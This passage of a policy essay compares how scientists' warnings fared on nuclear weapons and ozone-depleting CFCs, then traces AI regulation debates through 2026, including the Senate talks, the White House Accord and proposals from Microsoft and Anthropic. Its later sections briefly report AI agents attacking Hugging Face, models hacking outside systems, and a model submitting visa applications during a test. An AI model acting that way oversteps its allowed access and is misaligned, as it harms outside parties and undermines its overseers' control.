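The committee therefore asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the government could consider using it, with the approval of other nations and perhaps after an ultimatum. For the longer term, the committee discussed rationing uranium ore and tracking every pound of it. It admitted that any effective system would require countries to give up some sovereignty.

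The Franck Report reaches step four on the scale used here for warnings. It was also addressed to the right person, but Franck could not get to see Stimson and left it with his office. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, attached a note pointing out that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save by ending the war. About ten days earlier, Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. On 16 June the committee's scientific panel (Compton, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence) answered that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The four added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

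Officials in Washington had paid more attention to a different warning from the project. AI Impacts reports that one scientist complained that the fear of igniting the atmosphere had once "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that officials kept rediscovering it and sending the question back down. Physicists could answer it with a calculation, and the answer did not require changing the plan. To heed Franck's warning, the government would have had to give up a surprise attack in wartime for an agreement that might never come.

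Szilard then petitioned President Harry Truman. The final version of the petition, dated 17 July and with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held the petition for a week before it reached Stimson's office, and Truman apparently never saw it.

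The petitioners did not speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26% chose a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Another 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in the most effective way. The first option was vague enough to include bombing a city, so an official could have cited the poll to support either bombing a city or demonstrating the bomb first.

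The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's committee was right about the timing, while Groves had expected the American monopoly to last up to twenty years. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, since Stalin was already receiving reports from spies inside the project and might have built a bomb anyway.

### International ownership or a national monopoly

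In early 1946 the US government considered giving the bomb to an international body. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led a committee on the question, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its board of consultants. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind their report.

The consultants saw a weakness in inspection, because the same plants can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. If every country may run such plants, inspectors have to work out what each government intends, and a government can change its mind overnight. The consultants proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving countries with harmless activities such as medical research. Inspectors would then only have to find out whether a country had a forbidden plant. If a government seized one of the authority's plants,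 other countries would have perhaps a year's warning before it could build weapons.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Under the Baruch Plan, which he took to the United Nations in June 1946, violators would face certain punishment and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss inspection.

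Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Gromyko's proposal required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. A UN commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Baruch's additions made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, though it seems unlikely that Stalin would have accepted the softer original.

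Meanwhile, Congress had settled who would control the technology at home. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the army.

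Civilian control was the scientists' clearest political success. An earlier bill would have given military officers a large role, and hundreds of physicists formed associations, gave talks and lobbied Congress until the bill failed. But the new commission's main task was still to produce weapons, and the United States had more than 20,000 of them by 1961. The act also ended wartime cooperation with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and in 1957 it capped their liability for accidents.

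### From the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement in response, and Einstein signed it a few days before he died. Russell published it in July 1955 with eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates.

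The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It urged governments to admit publicly that they could not achieve their aims through a world war and to settle their disputes peacefully. The signatories thought an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would reduce tension, but did not expect it to survive the outbreak of war. The manifesto remains on step three because they had no means of enforcement to offer.

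The Russell-Einstein Manifesto also called on scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The main organiser was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. The meetings, which still continue, were private, and participants came as individuals, so a Soviet physicist could try out an idea without committing his government. Several participants advised their leaders at home.

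Outside the meetings, the chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists on a petition to stop nuclear tests and gave it to the United Nations in 1958. Parents had a more immediate worry, because radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth.

The negotiations then stalled over how to detect tests. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three. The two governments and Britain gave up on a complete ban and in August 1963 signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

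The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 helped reduce fallout. Levels of radioactive strontium and carbon in the environment fell over the following years, even though France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

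Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material, much as Franck's committee had suggested for uranium. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

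| What scientists asked for | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Keep fission research secret from Germany (Szilard, 1939) | Imposed secrecy once they were building the bomb themselves |
| Demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan (Franck Report, 1945) | Bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration |
| Put uranium and dangerous plants under an international authority (Oppenheimer and other consultants, 1946) | Failed to agree, then built national arsenals |
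| Put a civilian agency in charge (American physicists, 1945–46) | Created the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Renounce war and nuclear weapons (Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955) | Enlarged their arsenals for three more decades |
| Stop all nuclear tests (Pauling's petition, 1958) | Stopped tests above ground in 1963 |

### Whether the scientists changed policy

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, makes the best case for the scientists in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews. He argues that contacts such as Pugwash gave Soviet reformers ideas and arguments they could use when their leaders were willing to listen. In the 1960s, for example, Soviet officials saw missile defence as harmless because it only protected people. American scientists explained to Soviet colleagues that each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences, and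 in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such systems.

The timing of the test ban suggests that scientists played a smaller role. They had been demanding a ban for years, but the breakthrough came only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Scientists also disagreed about the treaty, and Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, testified against it. Both governments could accept the treaty because it let them keep testing underground. Scientists contributed most clearly by working out what instruments could detect, so that negotiators knew what kind of ban they could check. They had also helped make the public angry about fallout, and that anger probably made both governments more willing to sign.

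They had much less influence on the size of the arsenals. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended.

Most of the treaties that made those cuts binding have ended. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which left the two largest arsenals without a binding limit. Russia had already stopped allowing inspections. A complete test ban negotiated in 1996 has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The 1963 and 1968 treaties remain in force.

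### A warning from outside the industry

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular because they seemed safe. They do not burn, poison people or react with much, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gases eventually went. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine.

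The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
2. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react again, and one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so with less ozone, more people would get skin cancer. Because CFCs last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

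The two chemists had nothing to lose from a ban, and that September they called for an end to the use of CFCs in spray cans. The industry replied that the theory was unproven, which was true, since nobody had yet observed the ozone loss. But the damage had begun long before. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculates that instruments like today's satellites could have detected the loss in the upper stratosphere by the late 1950s. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent.

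DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 and newspaper readers in 1975 that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The commitment was voluntary, and DuPont would judge for itself when the evidence was good enough.

Consumers and a few companies acted first. Sales of spray cans fell, and the makers of Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from their products in 1975. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The ban cost manufacturers little because they could use pumps or hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper than CFCs.

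It also eased the pressure to act. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and as solvents for cleaning electronic parts, and these uses kept growing. Scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4% in 1984. DuPont spent several years looking for substitutes but wound down the work around 1980, when regulation began to look less likely. It had found chemicals that would probably work, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay more while CFCs were legal.

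### The Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this hole, and researchers took another two years or so to show convincingly that chlorine was the cause. Governments negotiated without waiting for that evidence, though some American officials resisted. According to press reports in 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel suggested that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream, which would have left users to deal with the risk.

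Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It had several parts that the nuclear agreements lacked:

- **Dated cuts.** Countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998.
- **Trade measures.** Members could not buy the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either. They would also restrict imports of products containing CFCs.
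- **More time for poorer countries.** Developing countries that used little per person could wait ten years before making the cuts.
- **A way to tighten the rules.** Members could speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote that also bound those who had voted against, without a new round of ratification.

The trade measures resemble what Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate treaties. A country that stayed out would lose its supply of the chemicals and some of its export markets, and this loss grew with every country that joined. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, is the usual example of a country that joined partly for this reason.

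China and India still did not join, because they were about to put refrigerators into hundreds of millions of homes and saw no reason to pay extra for a problem that rich countries had caused. In London in 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' additional cost of replacing CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, the year members brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

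DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and the American industry's lobby group came out in favour of international limits. But when three senators reminded the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the old promise, he replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere as well. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

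The promise of the 1970s therefore had some effect, since the senators could quote it. But by March 1988 DuPont had already supported a treaty that would halve its CFC market, and it expected to sell the replacements. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that a worldwide ban suited the company because it would move customers from a cheap product that many firms could make to an expensive one in which DuPont had a lead. Critics suspect AI developers who ask for regulation of a similar commercial motive, though DuPont's helped to protect the ozone layer.

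### What the treaty has achieved

In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, reported that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization, citing the 2022 scientific assessment it sponsors with the UN Environment Programme, says ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Scientists have since prepared a new edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year.

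The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and its greatest ozone shortfall was more than a quarter below the 1990 to 2010 average (WMO, 2026). The next year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. The levels of these chemicals are better evidence that the treaty works, because they don't depend on the weather. In the Antarctic stratosphere they have fallen by about a third since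 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

Some of the remaining damage comes from feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments exempted them because they expected feedstock use to decline and only 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.6% escapes. If that continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could take about seven years longer to recover. Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* reports that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly because factories need these chemicals to make the substitutes for CFCs.

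The substitutes caused another problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. That October the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the treaty. Rich countries must cut them by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment. The members could correct this side effect of their remedy because they already had a timetable, a fund and an annual meeting.

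### Why the outcomes differed

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Atomic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | The governments themselves |
| Substitutes | Found for most uses within about ten years | None that governments trusted as much |
| Measuring compliance | Production figures, checked against air samples | Good for tests above ground, poor for hidden material and warheads |
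| Cost of complying | Small, with help for poorer countries | Possible defeat if a rival cheated |

To protect the ozone layer, governments regulated products made by companies such as DuPont. But the US government was the builder, customer and regulator of the atomic bomb, so no higher authority could make it stop. This explains why the Franck Report failed even though it was one of the most complete warnings in this comparison, and why a much simpler demand from two chemists about ozone succeeded.

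The cost of complying also differed enormously. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, compares the official estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The US government expected the ozone treaty to cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion over the very long term, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The US would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had made the cuts alone. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the benefit to one country so far exceeded its cost that it had little reason to wait for others.

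A country that gives up nuclear weapons while others keep theirs gains much less than it would if all disarmed together, and it may put its survival at risk. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so they might not have protected it, but other governments have probably noticed that it was invaded after giving them up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been more successful than disarmament partly because most members only had to promise not to acquire weapons they didn't have, and many of them were already under an ally's protection.

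Monitoring helped the ozone treaty from the beginning, because countries had been measuring ozone together since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it (WMO, *Expanding the Watch*). In 2018 American scientists noticed that the level of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should. Other researchers traced much of the new emissions to eastern China without needing permission to enter a factory. The Chinese authorities acted, and the emissions dropped within about two years.

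This advantage is weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from WMO that its ability to track the recovery is shrinking. At their meeting that November, the treaty's members discussed a gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and the emissions scientists observe. They agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029 but not on new monitoring stations.

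### Substitutes or the treaty

Some economists think the Montreal Protocol gets too much credit. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions substantially between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any reduction. Richer countries, which had more to spend and more to protect, had generally cut more. On this view, governments mostly agreed to what they were already willing to do because replacements were available at a bearable price. The Ozone Secretariat gives this view some support when it explains that the treaty suited HFCs partly because substitutes already existed for many uses.

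In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a detailed history of the negotiations, Edward Parson puts more weight on regulation. DuPont's behaviour fits his account well, because its search for substitutes rose and fell with the threat of a ban. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFCs. Once the industry had a deadline, the Canadian company Northern Telecom stopped using them by 1992 and reported that it had saved money. Companies could see the treaty coming, so the cuts of the late 1980s do not show that it was unnecessary.

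Substitutes for CFCs seem to have been necessary, as no government would have banned refrigeration. But DuPont did not bring them to market for years, and only the prospect of a rule that also covered its competitors made them worth selling. Voluntary cuts by rich countries would also have done little to limit CFC use in China and India, which joined the Montreal Protocol after rich countries had offered to pay.

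AI resembles both cases. As with CFCs, a few private companies make the product, but governments also want powerful AI for their armies and economies, and each fears what a rival would do with a lead. A model that was nearly as useful and that people could reliably control would be the equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, and a credible deadline might make companies work harder to find one. However, DuPont's chemists knew by 1980 roughly which compounds would work, whereas AI developers would probably face the deadline without knowing how to meet it.

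## AI companies and governments since 2023: each asks the other to act

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He proposed an agency to license AI work above a certain scale and revoke licences, along with safety standards and independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Congress had still not passed such a law in September 2026, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded to new appeals by telling AI laboratories to take responsibility for themselves.

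### Support for regulation, opposition to bills

Altman supported regulation in general but objected to some of the rules that legislators proposed. About a week after the hearing, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. He soon withdrew the remark. OpenAI had also urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

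In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered much of what Altman had asked for. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying the federal government should make such rules, and Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before they release a model.

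A company can support one national law and oppose fifty state laws, which would be expensive to follow, without contradicting itself. But this position leaves the risk unregulated until Congress acts. By March 2025 OpenAI was also seeking less federal oversight than before. It asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, which would constrain the company far less than a licence.

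Developers also took opposite sides in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among backers who committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group formed in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Anthropic, which had endorsed California's second attempt at an AI safety law, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

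### What the law already requires

Three laws set most of the binding duties for frontier developers in Europe and the United States.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Much the same as in California |
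| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models against theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | No undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
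| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European law is the strongest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine those that refuse. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU left the duties for general-purpose models in place but agreed to postpone its separate rules for high-risk systems. The delay lasts until December 2027 for systems such as software that screens job applicants, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts.

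The two state laws mostly require openness. Developers must describe their precautions and follow them, but officials cannot reject the precautions as too weak or stop a release. The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while a 3% fine on revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

Even these laws have opponents in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override the states. If Congress did this without imposing duties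 of its own, American developers would have fewer binding obligations than they have now.

### Two weeks in September

Senators from both parties were already negotiating an AI safety bill when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The bill was the most likely route to a federal law that year, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), but the senators disagreed about how far it should go. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

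Their draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

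The commerce secretary would enforce the duty. In a second report three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) wrote that the secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The meaning of "reasonable" was not known outside the talks. Its definition would determine how much the law required, because a developer with no known way to control a superintelligence might argue that it had taken every reasonable step available.

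On the weekend of 12–13 September, Dario Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Microsoft joined them with a 15,000-word manifesto. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) summarised its message as "People matter more than AI." Shares in AI companies fell around the world on Monday 14 September.

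Trump said the same day that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. That week he wrote on his social media platform that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said the country had (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Altman told *Fortune* that it would be "insane" for companies not to change how they worked and for governments not to put guardrails around the technology.

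Bessent gave the administration's fullest answer on CNBC on 21 September. He imagined a laboratory employee announcing a 10% chance of an event that wipes out humanity, while the laboratories asked the government to relieve them of liability. "And we will not do that," he said. He held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack that summer on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said of the laboratories in general, "They can slow down any time they want to."

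Bessent's answer combined the question of who pays after a disaster with the question of how to prevent one. Amodei and Altman had mainly asked for rules to prevent disasters. Amodei's plan did not include a liability shield, a law that limits a company's legal responsibility for harm. The closest thing to one in the Senate draft was the clause overriding state laws, which might have removed some grounds for suing, depending on its wording. Bessent was right that regulation should not excuse a company from paying for the damage it causes, but the government can require tests and still leave the company liable.

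Bessent named who should act and suggested slowing down, but he did not say what would happen to a laboratory that carried on at full speed. Many of the warnings he was answering had the same gap. His reply is at step three on the scale this report uses for warnings.

### The White House Accord

The Senate talks had stopped by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated, and he thought the committee could take up a bill only in the short session after the election.

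That same day, 29 September, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord has four layers of control. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026) sets out these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

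| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent assessor judge whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
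| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The text allows for the measures to become law later, but it creates no new legal duty, and nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline.

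The accord has some advantages over a company's own safety framework. All six signatories accept the same four duties at once, so hiring an auditor puts none of them behind the others. A company that misses a public deadline also risks embarrassing itself in front of a president who can make business difficult for it. The auditors and board committees also go beyond what SB 53 requires.

Its weakness is that each company writes the standards its auditor will apply, so a company whose standards are too low can still pass an honest audit. The audit reports also go to a committee of the same company's board. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger but no one who could make the executives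 listen. An internal team without enforcement behind it could meet the same resistance.

### A task force and two proposals

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to run AI policy. Its leaders would be Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and was also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that its task included reconciling the factions in Trump's divided cabinet.

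An incident soon forced the new task force to act. During a test, one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force told laboratories to report such behaviour and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) covered its first meeting. California already required large developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines for those that did not. The federal government was now asking for something similar without a new statute, while also trying to override state laws.

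Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to replace such requests with law. She published a framework on 7 October under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards for frontier models. Government experts and outside organisations would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. An aide told Roll Call that government specialists might test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, since that takes secret knowledge, and outside testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

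This is a sensible division of labour, but the framework had no legal text and no penalties. The aide said penalties would emerge in negotiations and could be civil or criminal. Cantwell, who was not part of Thune's talks, had earlier co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so her position had hardened during the year. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers on the same day that Cantwell published the framework.

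Anthropic gave lawmakers a complete draft bill the same month. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which cited Politico. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk and already required Anthropic to plan for such risks, so the company was in effect asking Congress to add a power to block releases at that threshold.

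A threshold of 50 people makes a block easier to justify, because it is low compared with the extinction that Anthropic's researchers fear. But the word "imminent" would require officials to show, before anyone had used the model, that serious harm was close. They might manage this with a model that gives working instructions for a pathogen, because testers can check the instructions. It would be harder with loss of control, because its threshold is unknown. A rule based on measured abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, would be easier to apply than one based on a forecast of casualties.

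### Microsoft's account of the problem

Microsoft sells computing power to AI developers, has invested billions in OpenAI and trains its own models. In October its president, Brad Smith, complained that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). On 8 December he wrote that the technology industry had built a system that "no one within it controls or feels fully accountable to address", and that the same was true of countries (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). Smith, who runs one of the largest companies involved, describes the problem of many hands well.

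The accompanying report, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), assigns specific responsibilities to governments and companies. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. Companies that rent out computing power would identify their large-scale customers, much as banks must know who owns an account. Every AI agent would have an accountable owner and permission to do only what its task requires. The most dangerous systems would also have a shutdown mechanism controlled by someone outside the model.

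Giving each agent a named owner would at least show investigators where to start. It responds to a problem Widder and Nafus found when they interviewed engineers, who each assumed that someone else along the supply chain was dealing with the harm. The proposal is less clear about banning dangerous capabilities. Smith said it was "imperative" for governments to put them off limits, while the report's summary calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to do so. The summary is firmer on AI that improves itself without meaningful human oversight, for which it proposes limits that tighten as the risk grows.

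Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and suspects it of trying to shut out smaller rivals. Large companies can afford identity checks and safety tests more easily than small ones. But Microsoft wants mandatory government testing only at the true frontier, where few small companies compete. If Microsoft does ignore its own proposals, that is a better reason to make them law than to reject them.

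### Can a company slow down alone?

Developers argue that a company that slows down alone gives its place to a less careful one. If so, even without greed on anyone's part, the world gets the same dangerous model slightly later from people who worry about it less, and the cautious company loses the money and influence it could have used for safety.

Anthropic's six-week delay did not drive investors away, so the claim that a company cannot hold back on its own is false for short delays. The claim is still plausible for long ones, because six weeks was too short to test what happens to a company that gives up its lead.

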